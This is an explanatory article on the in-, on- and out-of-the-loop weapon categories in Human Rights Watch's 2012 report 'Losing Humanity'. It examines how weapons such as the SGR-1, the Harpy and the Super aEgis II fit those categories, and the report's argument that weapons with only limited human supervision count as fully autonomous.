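# The In-, On- and Out-of-the-Loop Weapon Categories in Human Rights Watch's 2012 Report "Losing Humanity"

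## What was the 2012 report, and what does "the loop" mean?

*Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots* is a 50-page report about weapons that could choose and attack targets with no human involved. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic released it jointly on 19 November 2012. The two groups said no such weapon existed yet, and they wanted governments to ban it by treaty before one did. To define what the treaty should cover, they sorted robotic weapons by whether a human commands the attack, supervises it with the power to call it off, or has no part in it. They called the last kind fully autonomous. They also applied that term to some supervised weapons, arguing that supervision can be so limited that the human effectively has no part in the attack.

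The boundaries between these categories affect which weapons a ban would cover. If a ban covers only machines that operate with no human involved, a government can avoid it by having a soldier watch a screen. Extending the ban to every machine that fires on its own while someone watches would include guns that navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles.

The 2012 definitions also came before the international efforts described in Human Rights Watch's 2014 follow-up, *Shaking the Foundations*. In April 2013 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinated, began to press for the same ban. A month later Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, called for national moratoria. That November the 117 states in the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms, agreed to hold a meeting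 of experts on autonomous weapons.

### Who wrote it, and on what evidence

The lead author, Bonnie Docherty, worked for both publishers. Harvard Law School lists her as a senior clinical instructor at the clinic and a senior researcher at Human Rights Watch. Two of the clinic's students, Julia Fitzpatrick and Trevor Keck, co-wrote the report. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, reviewed the technical content. He was hardly neutral, since he had been warning the public about armed robots for years and had co-founded a group that campaigned for their control.

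Human Rights Watch built its name on field investigations, in which researchers interview witnesses and victims of past events. Nobody had yet built a fully autonomous weapon, so Docherty and her co-authors worked from published sources, military planning documents and interviews with experts. These sources are good evidence of what armed forces wanted and how their planners talked, but much weaker evidence of how the weapons would behave around people. The report's claims about that behavior are therefore forecasts. Human Rights Watch also reported that many experts expected full autonomy in weapons within 20 to 30 years, and some expected it sooner. It called the United States a leader in developing the technology and listed China, Germany, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom among the other countries involved.

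The planning documents matter for another reason. The authors took much of their language from them, including the image of a loop.

### The loop

A loop is the sequence of steps from noticing something to acting on it, which repeats because the action changes the situation. Marra and McNeil (2013), in *Understanding "the Loop"*, explain it through John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and strategist who wanted to know why US pilots had beaten Soviet-built MiGs in the Korean War. Boyd concluded that the pilot who made decisions faster and more accurately had the advantage, because this disrupted the opponent's decisions. He divided the process into four stages: observe, orient, decide, and act. Engineers later used the same scheme to describe machines.

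Marra and McNeil illustrate the loop with a man who finds a boulder across his path. He looks at the boulder and the ground on either side (observe). He works out that the boulder is too heavy to push and too tall to climb, but that there is open space to the left (orient). He considers turning back, or climbing anyway and risking a fall, and decides to go left (decide). Then he walks (act). A person can do all this in a moment without being aware of it. A machine needs equipment or software for every stage, and an early mistake affects the stages that follow. If its sensors miss the open space on the left, good reasoning in the later stages won't reveal it.

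Suppose a machine gun is mounted on a mast at the edge of a military base. At night, its camera detects movement, and software compares the shape with stored patterns and labels it a person with a rifle. A person or a machine decides whether to shoot, the gun fires or doesn't, and the camera checks again. A human can relate to this sequence in three quite different ways.

Suppose first that the gun aims at the shape, sends a picture of it to a soldier, and fires only if the soldier commands it to. If the soldier is unsure or asleep, or the cable to the screen has failed, the gun does not fire.

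The gun could instead be set to fire after a few seconds unless the soldier presses a button, called an override, to stop it. The soldier would have the same picture and might have the same doubts, but doing nothing would no longer prevent the shot. To protect the person at the fence, the soldier would have to press the button in time, over a working connection.

In the third arrangement, the soldier switches the gun on at dusk and goes to bed, so nobody is watching the picture or has a button to press. Someone at the fence may be unable to tell this gun from the previous one, because a supervisor who never presses the button doesn't change what the gun does. Much of the argument about the 2012 definitions comes from this similarity.

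Marra and McNeil report engineers' own complaint that the four stages grossly oversimplify how people and robots handle information, because the stages overlap and feed back into one another. A harder problem is deciding where the loop begins and ends. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, uses the example of adaptive cruise control, which slows a car by itself when something is ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process includes steering and the choice to switch the system on, but merely watches over it if the process includes only keeping speed and distance, even though the car is the same in both cases.

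DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, finds the same problem with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. In 2022 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, described the fighter pilot as someone calling plays for a team. This raises the question of whether the pilot who called the play is in the loop when the uncrewed jet fires. DiNapoli notes that it is tempting to say the pilot is on the loop, as a supervisor. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, has described a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop.

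*Losing Humanity* is less exposed to this than most uses of the phrase, because it ties its classes to two named functions, selecting targets and delivering force. Switching on the gun at dusk does not put the soldier in the loop. The word "select" is still open to some dispute, because an officer who sets a gun to fire at any vehicle on a certain road has done part of the selecting hours ahead, without seeing any of the vehicles.

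### The rules that an attack has to meet

"Losing Humanity" argues mainly on legal grounds that it matters who performs the third step. International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, limits how armies fight, whichever side started the war. Two of its rules apply to every attack. Both apply, for example, when a patrol comes under fire from a rifleman on the roof of an apartment block and wants to fire back.

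The rule of distinction requires the patrol to direct its fire only at fighters and military objects, not civilians. It may shoot the rifleman but not the man filming with his phone on the balcony two floors down. Somebody therefore has to tell a phone from a weapon, and a frightened or curious resident from a spotter, quickly and at a distance.

Proportionality applies when the patrol considers calling in an aircraft to bomb the building. The rifleman is a lawful target, but there are families downstairs. The rule forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage, but it gives no formula for weighing the two. If the patrol can pull back round the corner, killing one rifleman gains very little. If he can fire on the only bridge a surrounded battalion can use to escape, killing him gains much more, though even that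 may not justify the bomb. The answer can change within minutes, even if the building and the people in it stay the same.

Another duty applies long before any battle. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires states that have joined the protocol to review each new weapon while they are developing or buying it, and to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. (The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.) Before an army buys a new rocket, for instance, its lawyers and engineers should ask whether crews can aim it well enough to hit a fuel depot and miss the town next door. For a robot that picks its own targets, the reviewers need to know what it will pick as well as how accurately it can hit it.

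Human Rights Watch and the clinic argued that fully autonomous weapons would fail both battlefield rules because they could not adequately tell soldiers from civilians or supply the human judgement that proportionality requires. The groups added that a machine has no compassion to restrain it, and that it would be hard to hold the commander, programmer or manufacturer accountable for an unlawful killing.

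Military officers had also connected the loop to the law. DiNapoli quotes Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal, who wrote in a 2003 journal article that the law expects the human at the end of the delivery chain to make the last assessment of proportionality. But neither rule explicitly requires a person to give the order to fire. The report's supporters and critics later disputed whether the rules imply this requirement.

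### Who came up with the three classes

Some later writers mistakenly credit the three-part scheme to Docherty. She and her co-authors presented it as already common, writing that robotic weapons "are often divided" this way, and cited no source. They also quoted the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), a long-range plan for drones that already used two of the three labels.

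The Air Force's planners expected that by 2047 computers would cut the time for Boyd's cycle to microseconds or nanoseconds, so that observing, orienting, deciding and acting would nearly merge into a single step, "perceive and act". As that happened, they wrote, humans would increasingly be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop", monitoring how the machine carried out certain decisions. They would still be able to override the system or change its degree of autonomy mid-mission. In the plan's ten working assumptions, the planners used "man on the loop" to explain "supervisory control", a standard engineering term.

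The same planners also described the third position, though they did not attach a loop phrase to it in that passage. They expected artificial intelligence to let systems make combat decisions without necessarily needing human input, but made any authority to kill depend on political and military leaders first resolving the legal and ethical questions. Other people had already used a loop phrase for this position. Marra and McNeil cite a 2011 law article by Markus Wagner, *Taking Humans Out of the Loop*, and an essay by Shane Harris, *Out of the Loop*. Marra and McNeil treat "in", "on" and "out of" the loop as the usual terms in a debate about drones, and complain that they are too imprecise to be of much use.

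DiNapoli traces the oldest of the phrases to a review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty completed for NASA in 1965, which divided control systems roughly into those with a human in the loop and those without. Pedelty meant the kind of loop control engineers study, in which a thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, switches the heating and reads the temperature again. Boyd did not work out his four stages until the 1970s. Marra and McNeil claim that people arguing about humans and the loop mean Boyd's cycle. Their claim therefore fits the Air Force plan, which uses his terms, better than it fits the history of the expression.

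This evidence doesn't settle who first grouped the three labels, but it shows that each was in use before November 2012. The Air Force had already used two of them to distinguish deciding from supervising, as Docherty and her co-authors later did. Air Force planners saw moving people from "in" to "on" the loop as the way to beat faster opponents, while Docherty and her co-authors saw it as a warning.

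*Losing Humanity* contributed three one-sentence definitions to the scheme, which others have since copied. DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon should stop talking about loops, yet he takes all three definitions from the report, which he dates to 29 November, ten days late. When a work is widely cited for a definition, readers can easily assume that the idea began there. The report's more original step was to use the categories to define the scope of a proposed ban, and then to widen that scope to include some weapons that a human still monitors.

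## What are the three categories, and which weapons fell into each?

All three definitions concern the same two jobs, selecting a target and delivering force. The human's part is what varies. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic defined the categories in the summary of *Losing Humanity*:

- A human-in-the-loop weapon can do both jobs "only with a human command".
- A human-on-the-loop weapon does them "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions".
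- A human-out-of-the-loop weapon is "capable of selecting targets and delivering force without any human input or interaction".

The definitions don't cover how sophisticated a weapon is, whether it moves, what it shoots at or whether civilians live nearby. A crude gun that fires at anything warm is therefore out of the loop if nobody supervises it, and a very advanced jet is in the loop if it has to wait for an order. Human Rights Watch did think some of these features mattered, and argued elsewhere in the report that weapons able to move, attack and target people would threaten civilians more than fixed defenses do.

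It's also unclear how much the human has to command. One drone pilot may watch a house for a day before choosing to strike it. Another operator may press a button when software marks a shape on a screen. Both give a command, but the second leaves most of the selecting to the machine. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2017) faced this problem when it applied the 2012 terms to 154 military systems that could find targets on their own. It treated 50 as in the loop because an operator kept the decision to attack, even though the software might already have detected, tracked, ranked and selected the target.

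### The report's examples

Human Rights Watch discussed missile defenses such as Phalanx under a separate heading. The table covers its other main examples, as it described them in 2012. Human Rights Watch explicitly assigned some of these to a loop category and only implied a category for the rest.

| Weapon | What the machine did | What the human did | Category stated or implied |
|---|---|---|---|
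| Predator and Reaper, US armed drones | Watched the ground, identified targets, fired on command | Flew the drone remotely and decided whether to fire | In the loop |
| SGR-1, South Korean sentry gun | Detected people and alerted a command center | Communicated with the person and decided whether to fire | In the loop, with a reported automatic mode |
| Sentry Tech, Israeli sentry gun | Detected movement at the Gaza border and alerted a distant post | Assessed the threat and decided whether to fire | In the loop, at least at first |
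| Guardium, Israeli patrol vehicle | Drove programmed patrols and reacted to unexpected events under programmed guidelines | Had control terminals, but an unclear part in any firing | In or on the loop, by implication |
| X-47B, US Navy test aircraft | Took off, flew a programmed mission and returned, without weapons | Started the mission with mouse clicks and monitored it | On the loop |
| Taranis, British prototype aircraft | Carried no weapons, but was a model for a long-range strike aircraft | Would control any later version from the ground | In the loop, as an expectation |
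| Harpy, Israeli radar-hunting drone | Flew to an area, searched for hostile radar signals and destroyed the target | No role mentioned after launch | Precursor, with humans supposedly in control of lethal decisions |
| SWARMS, US project for groups of drones | Flew many aircraft in coordination | Directed the whole group as one operator | On the loop, but possibly out of it in effect |

The Predator, the Reaper and the Sentry Tech are the easiest to classify as in-the-loop weapons, because each was armed and had a known operator who gave the order to fire. However, an Israeli division commander told *Defense News* that the army would have to keep a man in the loop for the Sentry Tech "at least in the initial phases of deployment". Human Rights Watch took this as a hint that the human might later be removed. That is a fair reading, but the remark doesn't show that the gun could already fire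 by itself.

The Guardium is harder to categorize. Its maker's brochure advertised "autonomous mission execution", which for a patrol vehicle may only mean driving the route. The vehicle could carry lethal equipment, but Human Rights Watch did not establish who would fire it. For SWARMS, the doubt was whether one person could really oversee so many aircraft.

### Sentry guns with more than one mode

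In 2010, South Korea installed SGR-1 robots for testing along the Demilitarized Zone, which separates it from North Korea. According to Human Rights Watch, the robot's heat and motion sensors could detect a person two miles away by day and one mile away at night. Soldiers at a command center then decided whether to fire its machine gun or grenade launcher. By this description, the SGR-1 was an in-the-loop weapon. However, Human Rights Watch also quoted a journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers as reporting that the robot had "an automatic mode, in which it can make the decision".

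If the journal was right, the need for a human command was a setting that could be changed. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) collects the evidence on both sides. Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team that built the robot, told the institute in 2007 that a human "should" make the ultimate decision about shooting. Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot was able to make it. The word "should" is weak evidence for that, and the journal's explicit mention of an automatic mode is stronger. He also lists academic and press reports of an autonomous function, though these add little if they all go back to the same few sources.

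Samsung told *Popular Science* in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically. These denials are also weak evidence because, as Velez-Green points out, neither Samsung nor South Korea could easily have admitted to an automatic mode after the bad press about killer robots on the border.

SIPRI later supported Samsung's account, reporting that the robot could only alert an operator, who then took control, and that each robot needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. But public sources conflict even on whether South Korea deployed the robot in the DMZ. SIPRI wrote that it never did, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there, yet the same passage cites a 2010 newspaper story headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ". South Korea had retired the robot by the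 time SIPRI published, and the public record still doesn't show for certain which category it belonged to.

The SGR-1 also shows how little "selecting" a target can involve. SIPRI found that sentry guns recognized people mainly by heat and movement and could not tell a civilian from a soldier. Velez-Green reports that Samsung's engineers dealt with this by programming the robot to treat any human in the zone as an enemy, so once it had detected someone, it had in effect selected a target. The soldier at the command center had to make any judgement about who that person was.

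With another South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, the existence of several modes is not in dispute. SIPRI reports that its maker, DODAAM, first designed it to carry out every step by itself, including a spoken warning to the person it had detected. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM gave it three modes:

- In the first mode, an operator enters a password to unlock the gun and then gives the command to shoot.
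- In the second, the gun acts by itself while an operator supervises and can override it.
- In the third, nobody supervises it in real time.

The Super aEgis II's three modes correspond to the three categories in "Losing Humanity". DODAAM said that all its customers had chosen the first mode. If so, owners were running every Super aEgis II in service as a human-in-the-loop weapon, though each could become an out-of-the-loop weapon without any change to the barrel, the cameras or the ammunition.

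### Aircraft that carried no weapons

The X-47B also fits the categories poorly, but for a different reason. The US Navy wanted an aircraft that could take off from a carrier, land on it and refuel without a pilot at the controls. Northrop Grumman, which made the X-47B, said the operator started the mission with mouse clicks and then watched, but did not fly the aircraft by remote control. Human Rights Watch wrote that humans "remain on the loop for the time being".

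That is accurate for the X-47B's flying. But the definition of an on-the-loop weapon concerns selecting targets and delivering force, and the X-47B did neither. Its two weapons bays could hold a combined 4,500 pounds, but the prototype carried no weapons, so strictly it did not fit any of the three categories.

This matters because an aircraft's ability to fly itself is a poor guide to whether it can attack without human command. A jet can land itself on a moving ship and still need a person to release each bomb. A soldier could steer a vehicle by hand while the gun on its roof picked its own targets. As with DiNapoli's cruise control, the label depends on the task being described. Human Rights Watch defined its categories on page 2 by two tasks, selecting targets and delivering force, but then applied the label to flying.

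Taranis, which Britain unveiled in 2010, was also an unarmed prototype with two weapons bays. Human Rights Watch expected it to keep a human in the loop because the Ministry of Defence had promised that such aircraft, if they entered service, would always be "under the control of highly trained military crews on the ground". A crew that ordered every strike would satisfy this promise, but arguably so would a crew that watched the aircraft choose its targets and could call off an attack, which would put the humans on the loop. Asked whether Taranis would one day choose its own targets, Air Chief Marshal Simon Bryant called this "a very sensitive area" and did not rule it out.

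### The Harpy

The Harpy is the most serious problem for the 2012 list. It is a loitering munition, an uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it, destroying itself. Israel developed it to attack air-defense radars. Human Rights Watch correctly described it as a weapon that flies autonomously to its patrol area, seeks hostile radar signals and destroys a target with an explosive warhead. But a few paragraphs later it wrote of the Harpy and the other precursors that "humans still retain control over the decisions to use lethal force".

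It's difficult to see where human control would enter the Harpy's attack. SIPRI describes how this family of weapons hunts radars. The drone flies to a set area by satellite navigation or along a programmed route, then turns on a seeker that detects radar. Programmed rules may rank the possible targets, and if the drone can't find its first choice, it moves on to another. SIPRI says that the Harpy does this "in complete autonomy". The Harpy is an out-of-the-loop weapon under the 2012 definitions because it selects the target and delivers the force without a human commanding or overriding it. Israel had been exporting it for years when Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist.

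The original listing could be defended by treating the choice of area and the launch of the drone as the lethal decision, but then no weapon would ever be out of the loop, because somebody switches on every weapon. A better defense is that the Harpy hunts for radars, whose signals are far easier to recognize than a fighter in civilian clothes. That is a good reason to worry about it less, but it doesn't change the category, because the definitions don't depend on the type of target. Human Rights Watch also introduced this whole group of weapons by saying that all of them would be able to target humans, which its own account of the Harpy doesn't support.

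A third defense is that it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded weapons such as the Harpy in an autonomous mode, as Bode and Watts (2023) note in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*. This carries some weight for later models with more than one mode, but less for the original Harpy, for which SIPRI lists only an autonomous mode. Human Rights Watch most likely put the Harpy in the wrong category.

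Armed forces had also seen such weapons as a distinct kind. The United States, Germany and Britain each began developing loitering munitions that could attack on their own, then cancelled them. SIPRI lists technical problems and cost among the reasons, but also controversy over autonomous targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times.

More recent writers mostly classify the Harpy as autonomous. Bode and Watts studied 24 loitering munitions and found that manufacturers advertise most of them as needing an operator's approval to strike, whereas analysts often describe the Harpy as autonomous. The US Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that some analysts consider it a lethal autonomous weapon system, the American term for a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The service adds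 that the Harpy's manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls it fully autonomous.

Singsit (2026), in *Palladyne AI gains US rights to IAI's HARPY, HAROP, Mini HARPY systems*, reported that an American company, Palladyne AI, will manufacture these weapons and market them to the US Department of War. The company's product page, *HARPY*, lists "Fully autonomous" among the highlights. Palladyne AI is thus using the name of the category that campaigners wanted to ban as a selling point, though it may not mean by the words what Human Rights Watch meant, and a sales page is not a legal classification.

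Newer drones in the Harpy family increasingly offer a choice of modes. SIPRI found that two upgrades of the Harpy, the Harop and the Harpy NG, could attack with or without a human in the loop. Palladyne AI's *Mini HARPY* page lists "Fully autonomous & MITL capability" (MITL stands for "man in the loop").

Arms makers and analysts use "man in the loop" more loosely than Human Rights Watch did. Janes, a defense publisher, quotes the maker's statement that operators of the Mini Harpy keep control "up to the last moment" and can stop an attack at any stage. SIPRI likewise describes a "human-in-the-loop" mode in which an operator supervises the drone and can abort until a few seconds before impact. The power to stop an attack is an override, so the 2012 definitions would make the drone an on-the-loop weapon unless it also needs a command before it dives. A buyer can't tell from the phrase alone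 whether the drone will strike if the operator does nothing.

### Capability and use

The wording of the definitions suggests that they classify weapons by capability. An in-the-loop weapon "can" select targets and fire only on command, and an out-of-the-loop weapon is "capable of" doing so without human involvement. On a literal reading, a gun with an automatic mode is not an in-the-loop weapon, even if its owner never turns that mode on.

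Human Rights Watch, however, classified real weapons by how armies were using them at the time. It wrote that the SGR-1 could not fire without a human command "at present", then noted in the next sentence that the robot also had an automatic mode. It also urged engineers to adopt a code of conduct for robotic weapons, "especially those capable of becoming fully autonomous". This wording implies that a weapon can have the potential for full autonomy without yet being fully autonomous. That distinction makes sense for a weapon that would need years of further development, but much less sense for one that needs only a different setting.

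Suppose a treaty bans fully autonomous weapons, and an inspector visits an air base with a Super aEgis II at its gate. If the ban covers capability, the inspector can find the gun in violation just by reading its manual, even though the base commander's objection that it has never fired without a password may well be true. If the ban covers only use, the gun passes. But the commander might expect a raid that night, doubt that the operators can keep up, and switch the gun to its third mode, and this could happen without anyone outside the base finding out.

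Others can therefore check compliance with a rule about capability before anyone is hurt. Such a rule also suits a ban on developing and producing weapons, because owners choose the settings only after production. But it would outlaw weapons whose owners always keep a person in command, and some governments would refuse to sign for that reason. Capability isn't easy to check either. Using only public sources, SIPRI could not establish whether 31 of its 154 systems could attack by themselves. A maker can also remove an automatic mode before an inspection and restore it later with a software update.

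A rule about use would not affect those owners and would apply only to actual attacks made without a person in the loop. But the army that fired would usually hold the evidence of whether a person was involved. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh to hit six Armenian military targets, including a bus full of volunteers. SIPRI says that Azerbaijan reportedly used the human-in-the-loop mode, but the wreck of the bus would have looked much the same in either mode.

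In a 2023 post on a blog hosted by the International Committee of the Red Cross, Bode and Watts described some loitering munitions as having a latent capability to attack without human assessment. They warned that without binding rules, the parties to a war may eventually use this capability to gain an advantage. The post quotes Wahid Nawabi, the chief executive of AeroVironment, who said of his company's Switchblade drone that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". Bode and Watts's prediction is plausible, because an army that is losing, or whose radio links the enemy has jammed, has a strong reason to turn on a mode that doesn't need radio links.

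The United States defines the weapons by capability and governs them partly by rules about use. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), American policy requires human judgement about how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, but this does not mean a human must be in the loop. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. A commander could therefore satisfy the policy by launching a Harpy at a carefully chosen area, although the weapon would be out of the loop by the 2012 definition.

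Human Rights Watch's 2012 definitions describe a robot that both selects targets and fires. They are harder to apply to newer systems that split these tasks between machines. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that software that combines sensor feeds and picks targets should count as part of the weapon, even when a separate drone delivers the explosive. An inspector who examined only the drone would find a machine that goes where it is sent, because the software that selects targets would be on a computer elsewhere. The paper also notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

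Human Rights Watch said that legal reviews of new weapons should examine "all configurations of the weapons", which lets reviewers judge each setting separately. Under Article 36, they could approve the Super aEgis II for use with the password and forbid its automatic mode. But under a treaty that bans the production of a whole category, states would have to decide whether the gun belongs in that category.

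## Why did the report count some supervised weapons as fully autonomous?

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic did not think that a human's ability to override a weapon was always enough to keep it out of the class they wanted to ban. *Losing Humanity* uses the term "fully autonomous weapon" for all out-of-the-loop weapons and for on-the-loop weapons that are "effectively out-of-the-loop weapons because the supervision is so limited" (p. 2).

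"Losing Humanity" returns to the rule on pages 46 and 47, where it recommends that states prohibit fully autonomous weapons by treaty. It says the ban should include weapons with so little human involvement that people are effectively out of the loop. For example, a supervisor might not have enough time to override a computer's decision to fire, or one operator might be unable to keep adequate watch over a swarm of dozens of aircraft. The report leaves the exact line between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy to "further study".

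By the three definitions alone, a gun is on the loop if its operator has a button that can stop it. Under the rule, the operator must also have a realistic chance of using the button when needed.

Some early readers overlooked that the report counted some supervised weapons as fully autonomous. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), a legal critique of the report by two lawyers at the US Naval War College, equated the Pentagon's "fully autonomous" weapons with the out-of-the-loop class alone. It said that Human Rights Watch had not suggested banning weapons with less autonomy, and gave supervised missile defenses as examples. This may have been right about the missile defenses, but it was wrong about on-the-loop weapons in general. *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, a November 2012 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, contrasted the report with a Pentagon policy issued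 the same week. It said that Human Rights Watch graded autonomy by how far humans select the targets, and the Pentagon by how far humans can intervene. That fits the three labels, but under the limited-supervision rule, Human Rights Watch's definition also depends on the power to intervene.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes fully autonomous weapons in shorthand as designed to select and engage targets "without human intervention". A reader who saw only that phrase would probably not guess that the category could include a weapon with a person at the controls.

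### The argument in steps

Neither passage sets out the reasoning in full, but it seems to go like this:

1. A human supervisor protects civilians by judging attacks and stopping the ones that look wrong.
2. Some supervisors cannot do this, because they have too little time or too much to watch.
3. When a supervisor cannot do it, the weapon hits the same people it would have hit with nobody watching.
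4. Such a weapon is therefore as dangerous to civilians as an unsupervised one, and a ban meant to protect civilians should cover both.

Schmitt and Thurnher opposed the ban, but their account of supervision supports step 3. They wrote that the "only substantive distinction" between supervised missile defenses and fully autonomous weapons is that a human with an override carefully monitors the supervised ones. By that account, a supervised weapon that nobody can monitor carefully is not substantively different from a fully autonomous one.

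Step 1 leaves out some of what a supervisor can do. A soldier who is too slow to prevent a gun's first wrong shot may still see whom it hit and switch the gun off before the second, which could save many people. An unsupervised gun would keep making the same mistake until someone checked on it.

Step 3 is also too strong for many real cases. A supervisor makes no difference only if they never have a chance to stop an attack. A supervisor who can examine half of the attacks may prevent about half of the mistakes. To include that weapon in the ban, Human Rights Watch would need the weaker claim that the supervisor prevents too little harm for the law to treat the weapon differently from an unsupervised one. This claim is reasonable, but it makes the rule a matter of degree, so someone would have to decide how much harm a supervisor must prevent for a weapon to be exempt.

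### Too little time to override

Suppose the sentry gun at the edge of the base fires three seconds after it sends the soldier a picture, but the soldier needs five seconds to see that the "rifle" is a fishing rod. The gun fires two seconds before the soldier can recognize the mistake, even though the soldier is alert and the override works. A second soldier at the screen would probably not help, because both would need about five seconds. The army would have to slow the gun down or make the picture much easier to read.

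Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who later reviewed the report's technical content, expected aircraft to make this problem worse. In *Developing autonomous fighting machines*, a 2011 article in The Engineer, he pointed out that an aircraft with no pilot aboard can turn and accelerate harder than a human body could bear, so a swarm might move faster than people can decide. He expected the operator to get snapshots of what was happening, with "the occasional chance of veto".

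An override also fails if its signal can't reach the weapon. Human Rights Watch did not mention this case when it recommended the ban, but the logic of its rule applies. Schmitt and Thurnher warned that enemies were getting better at jamming the links between uncrewed weapons and their operators. If a supervised weapon holds its fire whenever the link drops, jamming prevents some of the army's attacks but puts no civilians in danger. If the weapon keeps attacking, it is out of the loop for as long as the jamming lasts, even if its manual classifies it as supervised.

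### Too many machines to watch

Human Rights Watch's main example of a human with too much to oversee was SWARMS, an American drone project. It described one operator in charge of dozens or even hundreds of aircraft, and called real oversight of them "implausible to many experts".

The test behind the swarm claim was much smaller. Boeing (2012) announced in August that it and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory had flown two ScanEagle drones in Oregon in June. (Human Rights Watch dated the test to August.) An operator with limited flight training used a laptop and a military radio to task the drones and receive information from them. In the announcement, Boeing suggested that troops might one day use the technology for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and did not mention attacks. The test showed that one person could task two drones, which is very weak evidence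 about whether one person could supervise forty armed ones.

The phrase "many experts" also has little support. Human Rights Watch's source was the article in The Engineer, which quotes three specialists on the question. Sharkey, the only clear skeptic among them, later reviewed the report. He said that one person can't pay attention to more than one robot. Hisham Awad, who led a program of uncrewed vehicles at the arms company BAE, had a related worry about how much information an operator could take in before becoming overloaded. But Nick Jennings, a control systems specialist at the University of Southampton, was willing to accept an armed swarm if a human identified the target and gave the order, even if the drones then worked out among themselves which one would fire.

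Jennings's answer also shows why the number of aircraft can be a poor measure of the operator's workload. He described a reconnaissance mission in which a human chooses the area to observe and the drones decide how to cover it. Marking an area on a map takes about the same effort for two drones as for two hundred. Similarly, if forty armed drones all attack one target that a human has chosen, the human makes only one decision. The workload grows when each drone finds its own targets, because someone then has to check each one. An operator can therefore command far more drones than they can check targets for.

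Awad added that an operator of several vehicles can't view everything each vehicle detects, so a person or software has to choose which information to display. If software chooses, a supervisor might have time to study an attack and still miss a child in a doorway that the software didn't show on the screen.

Elsewhere in the report, Human Rights Watch raised the problem of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. It affects even a soldier who supervises one machine and has plenty of time. If the software has been right all week, the soldier may glance at the picture of the fishing rod, see the label "rifle" and let the gun fire, despite being able to stop it. Automation bias is harder to fit into the rule than a short delay before firing, because an inspector can time the delay but can't easily measure how much an operator trusts the gun.

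### A worked example

The effect of workload is easier to see with numbers. The figures below are invented for illustration and do not describe any real weapon.

Suppose one operator supervises 40 aircraft. Each identifies a target every 10 minutes, alerts the operator, and attacks unless the operator overrides it. Together the aircraft identify 240 targets an hour, or one every 15 seconds on average. A proper check, in which the operator looks at the picture and the surroundings and decides, takes 30 seconds, so the operator can check only 120 of the targets in an hour. The other 120 attacks go ahead without a proper check.

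The same arithmetic gives the largest group the operator could handle. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood studied how many robots one person can operate at a time. They related this number, which they called fan-out, to how long a robot stays usefully active and how long a person must spend interacting with it. Dividing the first time by the second gives a rough limit, which in this example is 600 ÷ 30 = 20 aircraft, half the number in the air.

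Small changes to the mission give very different results:

| Mission | Time between proposals | Time for a proper check | Share one operator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 aircraft, one proposal each every 10 minutes | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | Half |
| The same aircraft hunting warships on an empty sea | 15 seconds | 10 seconds | All |
| The same aircraft over a crowded city | 15 seconds | 5 minutes | One in 20 |
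| The same aircraft on a quiet night, one proposal each per hour | 90 seconds | 30 seconds | All |
| 10 aircraft, one proposal each every 10 minutes | 60 seconds | 30 seconds | All |

Every row has the same aircraft, software and override. A second operator would also change the first result, since two people could only just keep up with 240 proposals an hour. The same weapon could therefore go from properly supervised to effectively out of the loop within a day if its mission or staffing changed.

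Averages make the supervision look better than it is, because targets don't arrive at regular intervals. In the last row, the operator is busy only half the time, so anyone judging the system by its average workload would approve it. But if all 10 aircraft come across the same column of trucks at once, and each will fire in 60 seconds unless the operator stops it, the operator can check only two of the proposals before time runs out. The other eight attacks go ahead.

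The operator in the first row could also try to keep up by spending 15 seconds on each proposal. The records would then show that a human had reviewed every attack, even though the operator hadn't properly checked any of them. If the software is wrong once in a hundred times, the operator has to find two or three mistakes an hour among 240 proposals that mostly look fine, which makes automation bias likely.

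### The footnote that cites a supporter of autonomous weapons

Footnote 3, attached to the limited-supervision rule on page 2, draws on Jeffrey Thurnher, who a few months later co-wrote the critique with Schmitt. Thurnher was then a major in the US Army's legal corps and taught international law at the Naval War College. He was an unlikely source for Human Rights Watch because Thurnher (2012), in *No One at the Controls*, urged the United States to "fully commit itself" to autonomous targeting and argued that the laws of war would permit it in most circumstances.

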